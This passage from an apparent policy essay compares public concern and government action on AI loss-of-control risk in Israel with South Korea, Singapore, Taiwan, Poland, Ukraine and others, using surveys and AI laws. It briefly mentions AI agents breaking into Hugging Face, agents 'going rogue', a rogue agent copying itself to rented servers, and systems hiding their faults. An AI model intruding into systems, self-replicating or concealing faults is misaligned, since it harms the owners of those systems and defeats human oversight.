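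They were much more pessimistic about everyone else, with 76% expecting AI to increase unemployment and 77% expecting it to increase inequality. Aviram-Nitzan and Ben-Eliya suggest that many Israelis are aware of the risks but feel that things will work out for them personally, and warn that this could be a sign of complacency.

This gap limits what the survey can explain about existential AI risk, because human extinction would affect everyone. Israelis expect AI to have larger effects of almost every kind, good and bad, than people elsewhere do. If good experiences at work had made them optimistic about AI in general, they should expect less harm to society. The survey is still consistent with a weaker explanation, that people accept AI may do great harm but assume it will mostly affect others.

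People working in information and communications were the least likely of any occupational group to expect AI to raise unemployment, at 58%, compared with 84% of people working in education. This is what one would expect if material interest shaped their views. But technology workers were more worried than education workers about their own jobs. They belong to a group of industries in which 25% to 34% of people thought AI was likely to replace them, compared with 11% to 17% in education, manufacturing and health.

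A simple motive to deny bad news about AI would not produce that pattern. A programmer who watches an AI tool do half of her work can see both the threat to her job and the new companies opening around her. But the groups are small in a sample of about 1,000. Aviram-Nitzan and Ben-Eliya also found no significant overall difference in views of the labour market between people in occupations that AI might replace and people in those it might assist. Nobody seems to have asked Israelis in different occupations about losing control of AI.

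### Dependence on foreign models

Israelis may also worry less about existential AI risk because few of them make decisions about frontier models. This explanation does not depend on war or a rich technology sector. Israeli companies mostly build products on models that American companies train, so loss of control can easily seem like a problem for people in California. An engineer in Herzliya who uses one of these models to check contracts decides what her program shows to lawyers, but she has no say in whether the model is safe to release and would learn about a failed safety test from the news.

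The evidence for this dependence is mostly indirect. A government report from September 2026, described in the Jerusalem Post's *Israel ranks third globally in AI business as tech investment surges*, ranks Israel third in the world in commercialising AI. But the Innovation Authority's AI strategy says that Israel "cannot compete with global powers in a race of scale". The strategy prioritises applications for particular industries, supporting technologies such as chips and cyber security, AI in physical machines, and alliances that secure access to computing power. Training frontier models is not among them, although the AI Directorate wants a sovereign model.

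Some Israeli companies do train their own models. AI21 Labs in Tel Aviv released a large language model in 2021, and Lightricks in Jerusalem released a video-generating model in 2024. Neither release shows that Israeli companies train the most capable models. Safe Superintelligence is more relevant to AI risk. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded it in 2024 with offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, and the company said its only product would be a safe superintelligence.

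Open models also leave some decisions about AI to Israelis. Uzy Hadad, who heads the AI programme at the Jerusalem College of Technology, told Israel National News that a large Israeli company had paid enormous sums for commercial models before it switched to open-source ones, cut its costs by about 90% and adapted the technology to its needs. A company that runs a model on its own machines has to decide what the model may do and when to switch it off, even if a foreign laboratory trained it.

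Dependence may help explain why officials have neglected loss of control, but it does not explain well why concern differs between Israel and other countries. Kenya and Nigeria do not train frontier models either, and Pew found people there more worried about AI in daily life than Israelis were. People can also fear a danger more because someone else controls it, which is one reason some passengers are afraid of flying.

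### Who is heard as an expert

In the September interview, Hadad said much of the public's fear of AI comes from popular culture and decades of science fiction. He also said the debate about safety was inseparable from a struggle over an enormous market. Large companies sell closed models, while open-source models let customers do similar work for much less. Regulation might protect the public, but it could also strengthen the large companies and keep smaller rivals out.

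Large AI companies may have a commercial interest in regulation, because they can afford lawyers and safety tests more easily than start-ups can. This does not show that the danger is invented, since a company with such an interest may still be right about what its models can do. Companies that want to release models quickly also have an interest in playing the danger down. Some of the warnings come from people outside the companies, such as Yoshua Bengio.

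Hadad's technical argument is weaker. He describes a language model as a system that predicts the next word, and says that its more sophisticated abilities come from connecting it to other tools. But those tools would also let a model do damage. OpenAI's agents could not have broken into Hugging Face without them. Like Lehman-Wilzig, he plays down the danger of conscious machines, though loss of control does not require consciousness.

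He is more worried that people will depend on machines to read, write and think for them until they lose the ability to do it themselves. That fear is closer to loss of control than he suggests, because people who can no longer check an AI system's work would struggle to notice when it had stopped doing what they wanted.

Shwartz Altshuler and Sierra's *Safeguarding in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an English summary of their Hebrew book published by IDI, also proposes to begin with people's vulnerability instead of focusing only on "abstract existential risks" or technical debates. They divide vulnerability into physical, emotional, cognitive, financial and social kinds, and focus particularly on children, older people, Arab citizens and the ultra-Orthodox. A typical victim in this approach is an old man who loses his savings to a voice-cloning scam and needs help whether or not AI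 ever escapes human control.

Shwartz Altshuler and Sierra do not deny existential risk, but they want to avoid both technological optimism and "catastrophic speculation". Their strongest argument is that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction, because harms may become visible only after they are deeply embedded. That argument would also support preparing for catastrophe, since it applies at least as well to a system that hides its faults as to a chatbot that makes teenagers lonely. Oddly, their proposed safeguards include the possibility of machines controlling humans instead of the reverse, which is close to what people who warn about loss of control want to prevent.

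Other Israelis take the larger danger seriously. The best known is probably the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Krieger's article *AI*, published in the London newspaper Jewish News in September 2026, quotes the Israeli entrepreneur Shiran Mlamdovsky Somech, who works with generative AI. She called the gap between the speed of development and the ability to control it "a genuine threat", and said the warnings rested on real events. Yet she opposed a slowdown by the West alone because it would hand leadership to authoritarian states. She would rather build better defences, which she compared to the strong brakes that let a racing car go faster.

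Krieger also interviewed Eze Vidra, whose venture fund has invested in generative AI since 2019. Vidra described keeping powerful systems aligned with human values as one of the field's hardest unsolved problems and called for independent testing. Zeev Farbman, the chief executive of Lightricks, dismissed fears that AI will destroy humanity as "hysteria" that could distract from human misuse of the technology. He doubted that executives launching new models and seeking huge valuations seriously wanted to slow down.

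All three have a financial interest in AI, but they disagree about the danger. Krieger presumably chose people with different views, so the interviews cannot show which opinion is more common in the industry. They do show that people with a financial interest in AI don't always dismiss the danger. That interest may even encourage concern, because Israel's large cyber security industry could sell protection against uncontrolled AI agents. Mlamdovsky Somech called AI safety "the next competitive advantage".

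The advice these experts would give an Israeli official varies less than their views on extinction. Hadad and Farbman would tell him to concentrate on misuse, Shwartz Altshuler and Sierra to concentrate on vulnerable people, and Mlamdovsky Somech to build safeguards without letting the West fall behind. None of them proposes an Israeli programme for testing frontier models, although Vidra's call for independent testing comes close.

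### One workforce for the army and industry

Many Israelis move between the army, companies and universities, so their economic interests and military identity overlap. The army conscripts most Jewish Israelis at 18 and sends some of the most able to technological units. After several years they leave to work for a company or study for a degree, but many remain reservists whom the army can call back. For example, a woman can write software for an intelligence unit at 20, study computer science at 24, work for an AI start-up at 28 and return to her unit when a war begins.

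Ynet reports that reserve duty during the present wars took so many technology employees away from work that it repeatedly delayed development. This is a small example of war using up time that might otherwise go to AI, though most of these employees would presumably have worked on products rather than on the dangers of advanced systems.

Some people also move from defence companies to AI firms abroad. According to headlines in Calcalist's *Income Tax* section, one engineer went from Rafael, a state-owned arms maker, to work on the iPhone's Portrait Mode and then to a $300 million deal with OpenAI, while veterans of Sayeret Matkal, an army special forces unit, raised $22 million to teach English with AI. Both are success stories, and there seem to be no good figures on how common such moves are.

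Academics also move between the military, government and universities. Isaac Ben-Israel, the retired major general who helped lead Netanyahu's 2018 AI plan, was also a professor at Tel Aviv University. As a result, a general, an entrepreneur and an academic appointed to the same government committee may have served together.

These connections could lead experts to notice more of the same things. Someone who learned about AI by trying to find an enemy will probably think first about what an enemy might do with it. But the same experience can also teach people how AI goes wrong, and the intelligence officers who told Abraham about Lavender had that experience. Shared careers therefore make it easy for a view to spread, but don't determine which view spreads.

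### The American comparison

A large AI industry is not enough to keep public concern about AI risk low. The United States has far larger AI companies than Israel, and its investors and workers have more money at stake. Yet in a Quinnipiac poll, nearly three-quarters of Americans said they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

The comparison is less decisive for a small country that depends heavily on technology. *The Contribution of Israel's High-Tech Sector to Economic Resilience and Macroeconomic Performance*, a paper from Reichman University, puts the sector at 20% of Israel's GDP in 2023, twice the American share. Perhaps concern falls only when technology makes up as large a part of the economy as it does in Israel. Most of the leading AI companies also make their decisions in the United States, and Americans hear the warnings as domestic news. Dependence on foreign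 models may make Israelis feel that the problem belongs to someone else, which would be another reason to expect more worry among Americans.

A better test would compare Israel with a place that depends about as much on technology. The Reichman paper ranks Israel as a technology hub second only to California. A pollster could put JPPI's question to Israelis, Californians and people in the rest of the United States. If Californians turned out to be as worried as other Americans, it would be hard to argue that the technology sector's economic weight keeps Israelis calm.

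## How other states under military threat treat AI risk

If military threat alone is enough to keep people from worrying about AI, it should have the same effect in other threatened countries. Millions of South Koreans live within range of North Korean artillery, and Russia has been bombing Ukrainian cities since 2022. People in both countries should therefore be unusually calm about AI, and neither government should have done much about loss of control. One threatened country where either prediction fails would refute the claim, although threat could still lower concern in Israel in combination with something else. If people in a country without serious enemies worry as little about AI as Israelis do, military threat may not be why Israelis are calm.

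### Which states to compare

In this section, a security-focused state is one that conscripts its citizens, spends at least 2% of its economic output on defence, and has a neighbour that has attacked it or claims its territory. South Korea, Taiwan, Estonia, Finland and Ukraine meet all three conditions. Singapore has conscription and a large defence budget, but no neighbour threatens to invade it. Poland and Sweden are useful additions because both have good survey data. Poland spends heavily on defence and borders Russian territory but has no conscription. Sweden has brought conscription back.

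Active war and standing threat should affect concern about AI differently. A woman in Kharkiv who spends the night in a metro station loses hours in which she might have read about AI. A South Korean reservist who has never heard a real siren loses no such time on an ordinary day, although he has served in the army and grown up with an enemy across the border. If Israelis worry little about AI because war takes up their attention, they should resemble Ukrainians more than South Koreans. If the reason is gratitude to the army, they should resemble both.

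This comparison also has to use attitudes to AI in daily life as a proxy for concern about losing control of it. Pew's 2025 survey covered South Korea, Poland and Sweden, but not Singapore, Taiwan, Estonia, Finland or Ukraine. Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026) uses a survey from February to May 2026 that added Singapore but not the other four.

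### Low concern in South Korea

The answers that Pew Research Center received in 2025 to its question about AI in daily life were, in per cent:

| Country | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 21 | 34 | 29 | 16 |
| South Korea | 16 | 61 | 22 | 1 |
| Japan | 28 | 55 | 16 | 1 |
| Sweden | 31 | 45 | 22 | 2 |
| Poland | 37 | 42 | 15 | 6 |
| Median of 25 countries | 34 | 42 | 16 | – |

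Israel and South Korea were the only two of the 25 countries where excited people outnumbered concerned ones. Among people who leaned one way or the other, 42% in both countries leaned towards concern, compared with 54% in India, the next lowest. This is the best evidence from abroad that living under threat makes people calmer about AI. But both countries also depend on technology exports, so economic interest could also explain the result.

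South Koreans and Israelis differ mainly in how many chose the middle answer, and some of that difference may come from how they were interviewed. Poushter and colleagues polled South Koreans by telephone and Israelis face to face. Every country where more than 6% of respondents gave no answer was polled face to face.

Neither trust in government nor familiarity with AI explains why both publics are calm. Nearly three-quarters of Israelis trusted their own country to regulate AI, compared with 55% of South Koreans, which was exactly the median. Only 21% of South Koreans had heard a lot about AI, and just 6% of those aged 50 and over had. In many countries, people who have heard less about AI are more worried about it, which makes South Koreans' calm more surprising.

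Japan's result suggests that region accounts for some of the gap between South Korea and the median. Japan is also within range of North Korean missiles, but it has no conscription and has not fought a war since 1945. Its share of mainly concerned people was 6 points below the median, while South Korea's was 18 points below. If something common to East Asia explains Japan's gap, and military threat explains the rest of South Korea's, then threat accounts for 12 points. That estimate is generous, because the two countries differ in many other ways.

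South Koreans are also much less calm when a pollster names a specific harm. According to Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026), around seven in ten or more expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, and around four in ten or more expect it to widen the gap between rich and poor. Yet 61% still felt equally concerned and excited in 2026, and 21% were mainly excited. That leaves at most about 18% mainly concerned. (Pew Research Center calls Israel the only country where excitement prevailed in 2026, so it presumably treated South Korea's gap of a few points as too small to count.)

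People can therefore score low on the general question and still worry seriously about a particular danger. If a pollster asked South Koreans about losing control of AI, most might say that worries them too, and the same could be true of Israelis.

### South Korea's safety institute and AI law

South Korea's government has done much more about loss of control over AI than Israel's has. In November 2024 it opened an AI safety institute in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul. The Korea Times (2024) reported that the institute would lead the country's research on risks such as abuse and loss of control. The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* gives examples of loss of control such as AI weapon systems, superintelligence and autonomous replication, as when a rogue agent copies itself to rented servers.

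South Korea's AI Safety Institute existed before the law that now provides for it. Parliament passed the AI Basic Act, which combined 19 bills, on 26 December 2024, according to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The act took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The official contents list from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) includes Article 12, on the AI Safety Institute, and Article 32, on an obligation to ensure AI safety.

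*Toward a Safer Global AI Ecosystem and Digital Citizenship*, by the institute's director, Kim (2025), reproduces the Korean text of Article 12, under which the science minister may operate an institute to protect people's lives, bodies and property from the risks of AI. The institute's tasks are to define and analyse risks, study policy, develop evaluation methods, research safety technology and standards, cooperate with other countries, and support the safety measures that Article 32 requires. The word "may" means that a later minister could close the institute without breaking this article.

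The act also covers AI in infrastructure, a use that Israel's AI Directorate expects to spread within a few years. The *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (CSET translation, 2025) defines "high-impact" AI to include systems used in energy supply, drinking water and nuclear facilities. A Korean water company that used AI to run its pumps could therefore come under special rules.

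Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, reports that South Korea was the first country to set legal safety requirements for frontier AI. The law has had little effect so far. The government believed that no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria, and that no domestic service yet counted as high-impact. Officials would not investigate or penalise companies for at least a year. After that, a company that ignored an order to correct a violation could be fined up to 30 million won (about $20,300). The act exempts military AI used only for defence or national security.

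The institute's work is also less focused on loss of control than its founding documents suggest. According to MLex, Kim said the leading safety institutes were moving from hypothetical threats towards malicious uses of AI. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Safety Research Director* reports that the Korean institute does not plan to publish the results of its evaluations. But the institute hasn't abandoned the subject of loss of control. It has worked on a map of AI risks with the Institute for Security and Technology, which links the project to growing concern about diminishing human control of autonomous systems.

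Diplomacy and industrial policy seem to have mattered more than public worry in the decision to found the institute. A ministry official told Jie that the law reflected growing public concerns, but in Pew's survey in early 2025, South Korea had the smallest share of people who were mainly concerned about AI. The country hosted an international summit on AI safety in May 2024 and opened its institute six months later. At the opening, Kim said it would help Korean companies reduce risks that could hold back their competitiveness. In his slides, he also calls it an "AI Sherpa Institute", because it is supposed to guide companies towards using AI safely, and includes the aim of making South Korea one of the world's top three countries in AI.

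South Korea also treats AI as a race, which makes it a more relevant comparison for Israel. It has national ambitions in AI, a permanent military threat and a fairly unworried public, yet its government has an institute that studies loss of control over AI. According to Digital Today, the institute also has an agreement with OpenAI, and an official hoped it would help the two evaluate the safety of the most advanced models and autonomous agents. Israeli officials who think a small country can do nothing about models trained abroad could ask for a similar agreement.

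South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, has also given a warning like Netanyahu's. South Korea presided over a Security Council debate on AI on 24 September 2025, according to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). In his speech, published in The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Jaemyung's Opening Remarks at the UN Security Council Open Debate*, Lee cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's comparison of today's AI to a tiger cub. Lee said the cub might become "a fierce beast that devours us" or a lovable cartoon character. Netanyahu's 2023 warning was more explicit about machines controlling people, but when Lee spoke, South Korea had already set up an AI safety institute and passed an AI law.

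### Singapore and Taiwan

Singaporeans are about as optimistic about AI as Israelis, although Singapore is not under threat of attack. Cave's *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds* describes a Gallup survey of at least 1,000 people in each of 37 countries. More than two-thirds of respondents in Singapore, Israel and Nigeria thought AI would mostly make daily life better. The share was above 90% in China and Vietnam, while only 36% in the United States saw AI as mostly helpful.

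*AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) found that optimism outweighed concern across the 37 countries surveyed, but the seven rich Western countries dominated the list of the most concerned. Diego-Rosell told Cave that the attitudes common in Western countries were "pretty unique". If he is right, Americans, Britons and Canadians may be unusually worried, rather than Israelis being unusually calm. Israel looks like an exception mainly because people tend to compare it with the United States and western Europe.

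Frequent use of AI may explain some of the optimism. Singapore and Israel both have a larger share of daily users than the United States, and in almost every country Gallup polled, the heaviest users were the least anxious. Among Americans, however, less frequent users were more worried (80%) than people who had never used AI (74%), while daily users were the least worried (68%). Being less worried may also lead people to use AI more.

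Singapore's optimism is also typical of its region. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that South-East Asian countries are consistently the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it. But optimism does not prevent worry about loss of control. A start-up adviser in Vietnam who works for the National University of Singapore's enterprise arm told Cave that concern was rising in Singapore as news spread of AI agents going rogue, news that Israelis have also read. This is only one man's impression.

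In *AI becomes a top global concern*, Zhang and Johnson describe a Public First survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Singapore and Poland. Just over a third of respondents ranked the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of geopolitical rivalry. Losing human control of advanced systems was among the most common fears. Zhang and Johnson give no separate figures for Singapore or Poland, but neither is among the five countries they name as most pessimistic about AI's effect on society.

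Kim lists the Singapore government's safety institute as a member of the international network. In 2025 Singapore hosted a meeting at which researchers from the United States, China and elsewhere drew up the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for AI safety research. One of its three areas is monitoring AI systems and intervening after their release, which bears directly on loss of control. Singapore trains no frontier models, so a country can support such work without building them. Singapore's motive may be as much diplomatic as protective, because a small trading state benefits from being a place where Americans and Chinese can still meet.

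Taiwan has no figures comparable to Pew's. Its military situation is closer to Israel's, since China claims the whole island and has not ruled out taking it by force. Freeman Spogli Institute's *Taiwan's AI Basic Act Can Be a Model for Asia* says the act has only 20 clauses and took effect on 14 January 2026. Baker McKenzie (2026) lists its seven principles, which include cyber security and safety as well as human autonomy, the principle closest to loss of control. But the act places no obligations on private companies, as Li and Hsiung point out in *AI Watch*.

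The Taiwanese government has started to put the principles into practice. Its digital ministry has issued the first version of a framework for classifying AI risks, according to Morrison Foerster. In May 2026 the cabinet set up a committee to oversee AI policy. Taipei Times (2026) reports that the committee is supposed to develop the industry while protecting social welfare and human rights, and that the act is meant to protect children's development. This language is much milder than Israel's talk of an AI superpower, although Taiwan faces a larger enemy, so a military threat evidently doesn't force a government to describe AI as a race for survival.

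Kim does not list Taiwan among the ten members of the network of safety institutes. Most governments do not recognise Taiwan, and many international bodies exclude it for that reason, so its absence is little evidence of how seriously it takes AI risk.

### Russia's neighbours in the European Union

Concern about AI is rising in Poland and Sweden, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a threatening neighbour keeps such concern low. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of people who are mainly concerned about AI rose by 8 percentage points in Poland and 9 in Sweden, the two largest increases that Pew Research Center reports. The share is now about 45% in Poland and about 40% in Sweden, both above the 2026 median of 37%. People in Poland are also unusually worried about job losses and inequality.

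The threat from Russia is unlikely to have caused the increase in concern, since concern also rose by 7 points in the Netherlands and 4 in Australia, which are much further from the fighting. But if the threat crowded out concern, the rise should have been slower in Poland and Sweden, and it was fastest there. Poland is the stronger evidence because it borders Ukraine, where the war has gone on for more than four years.

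People in countries under military threat can also rank a danger from information technology above others. Pew Research Center (2025) found that in South Korea, Poland and Sweden, as in Britain and the United States, more people considered the spread of false information a threat than any other issue in the survey. This worry is about people misusing technology rather than losing control of it, but it is hard to explain if military danger leaves people unable to worry about anything else.

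For Estonia and Finland the evidence is thinner and only about jobs. *How concerned are Ukrainians that AI will replace their jobs?* (2026), by the Ukrainian pollster Rating Group, draws on a survey of 61 countries in late 2025. It lists Estonia, Latvia and the Nordic countries among the ten or so in Europe where workers were calmest about being replaced by AI. This gives the threat explanation little support, because the list includes Croatia, Germany and the Netherlands as well as Estonia, Latvia and Finland, which border Russia.

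Estonia and Finland do not need their own safety institutes to have some public provision for loss of control, because both are EU members. The EU's rules for the most capable general-purpose models apply there, and the accompanying code of practice covers loss of control. Kim lists the EU's AI Office as a member of the network. Estonia therefore has rules on loss of control even if its ministers never think about the subject, while Israel has none. This difference comes from EU membership, so it is not evidence of which country feels safer.

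### Ukraine

Ukraine is the best case for separating the effect of war from that of economic interest. It has been fighting a full-scale invasion since February 2022, but technology makes up a much smaller part of its economy than of Israel's. If Ukrainians are as unconcerned about AI risk as Israelis are, war may be enough to keep concern low, even without a large technology sector. Much greater concern in Ukraine would mean that war alone is not enough.

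Rating Group surveyed 1,000 Ukrainians by telephone in November 2025. Of those in work, 30% were worried that AI would replace them and 69% were not. The self-employed were the least worried, at 19%, compared with 40% of people temporarily out of work. These results put Ukrainians among the least worried people in Europe, as we would expect if war crowds out concern about AI.

However, the Germans and the Dutch, who are not at war, were similarly calm. War could also reduce fear for jobs without distracting people from AI. The army has taken so many men out of the workforce that employers struggle to fill posts, which gives workers little reason to fear losing their jobs to robots. The sample also excludes the occupied territories and places without Ukrainian mobile coverage, so it misses some of the people whose lives the war has disrupted most.

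The war has not kept Ukrainians from learning about AI. In January 2026, almost four years into the invasion, nine in ten knew about it. Babel's *90% of Ukrainians know about artificial intelligence* takes this figure from a telephone survey of 1,003 people by the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology. The share using AI rose in a year from 21% to 36% among people aged 30 to 44, and from 9% to 25% among those aged 45 to 59. Komersant's *27% of Ukrainians regularly use AI, according to a KMIS poll* reports on the same survey.

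Gradus' *85% of Ukrainians use AI, but only 6% pay for it* reports a far higher figure from March 2026, which includes occasional users. Occasional use can't explain the gap, because more than 60% of the Kyiv institute's respondents did not use AI at all, so the two pollsters must have reached rather different people. Both surveys nevertheless show that many Ukrainians had enough time and attention to take up a new technology during a war. These figures don't show whether Ukrainians had also heard warnings about extinction.

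Ukraine's government attended the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, as Israel's did, but it has no institute on Kim's list. Military AI is much more important to it, particularly software that guides a drone to its target after Russian jamming has cut the link to the pilot. A Ukrainian soldier who owes his life to such a drone has as much reason as any Israeli to be grateful for AI. If a pollster found that Ukrainians were nevertheless very worried about losing control of AI, that would seriously weaken the argument from military identity.

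The Russian poll is the only one from a country at war about losing control of AI, and most respondents took the danger seriously. Russia has conscription, very high defence spending and a state that treats AI as a source of power, so the result is evidence against securitisation as a cause of low concern. It is weaker evidence against the explanation that war leaves people little attention for AI risk, because most Russians live far from the front.

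### Israel beside each case

| State | Threat | Public concern about AI | State safety body | Domestic AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | At war for most of the time since October 2023 | Low | None announced | Many companies, mostly using foreign models |
| South Korea | Standing threat from North Korea | Low in general, high about jobs | AI Safety Institute, opened in 2024 | LG, Naver and Kakao train large models |
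| Singapore | No openly hostile neighbour | Two-thirds expect AI to improve daily life | AI safety institute | A state-backed programme trains regional language models |
| Taiwan | Standing threat from China | No comparable figure | Strategy committee, but no institute in the network | Leads in making advanced chips |
| Estonia | Standing threat from Russia | Low about jobs | EU AI Office | Mostly small companies |
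| Finland | Standing threat from Russia | Probably low about jobs | EU AI Office | A few, including Silo AI, now owned by the American chipmaker AMD |
| Ukraine | Full-scale war since 2022 | Low about jobs | None in the network | Mostly applied and military AI |

South Korea also faces a standing military threat and wants to lead in AI, and its public was about as unconcerned about AI risk as Israel's, but its government founded an AI safety institute. None of these factors can by itself explain why Israel has no such institute. Active war might, since South Korea is not fighting one, but Israel approved two large AI plans during the 2026 ceasefire without announcing any provision for loss of control over AI.

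South Korea does have something to gain from an institute that Israel lacks. Its companies train large models and want to sell them abroad, so a national body that can certify their safety is useful to them. But Singapore has no comparable developers and also founded an institute. Hosting international meetings on AI safety may be a better explanation, because both countries have done so. The war began before Netanyahu could hold the meeting on AI that he had proposed for Israel. If a summit in Jerusalem would have led to an Israeli institute, as the Seoul summit seems to have helped to do in South Korea, then the war is partly responsible for Israel not having one. This argument rests on several uncertain assumptions, but no other comparison links the war as plausibly to the Israeli government's inaction.

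Singapore is rich, technologically advanced and optimistic about AI without having an enemy at its border, so Israel might be just as optimistic in peacetime. Poland has an enemy at its border but is more worried about AI than most countries. Military threat alone is therefore unlikely to determine how concerned people are. It may still matter in combination with a large technology sector, which Israel and South Korea have and Poland doesn't.

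The evidence from Ukraine doesn't yet rule out any explanation, because fear of losing a job to AI is too different from fear of losing control of AI. Taiwan's policy is the closest match to Israel's. Both face a military threat, have economies built on technology, and use general principles instead of rules for frontier models. The choice of principles over rules could be an effect of the threat, or it could be what most governments do when they first write a law about AI.

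The Israeli and South Korean results are more surprising because both countries are rich. According to Pew Research Center, a median of 40% of people in high-income countries were mainly concerned about AI in 2026, compared with 31% in middle-income countries, though income predicts this general mood much less well than it predicts fear for jobs. Based on income, Israel and South Korea should have been slightly more worried than average, but both were much less worried. Region can explain some of South Korea's result and much of Singapore's, but Israel has no obvious regional group to compare it with. In Turkey, the only other Middle Eastern country in Pew's 2025 survey, 26% were mainly concerned and 19% were mainly excited.

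Only two countries under threat clearly show low concern, so one more case could change the conclusion. *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, by Lau and Nugroho, reports that Gallup is asking about AI in more than 140 countries in 2026. If the results include Taiwan, Estonia, Finland and Ukraine, researchers could compare each with an equally rich neighbour that faces less danger. Finland and Denmark would make a good pair, as would Estonia and Slovenia.
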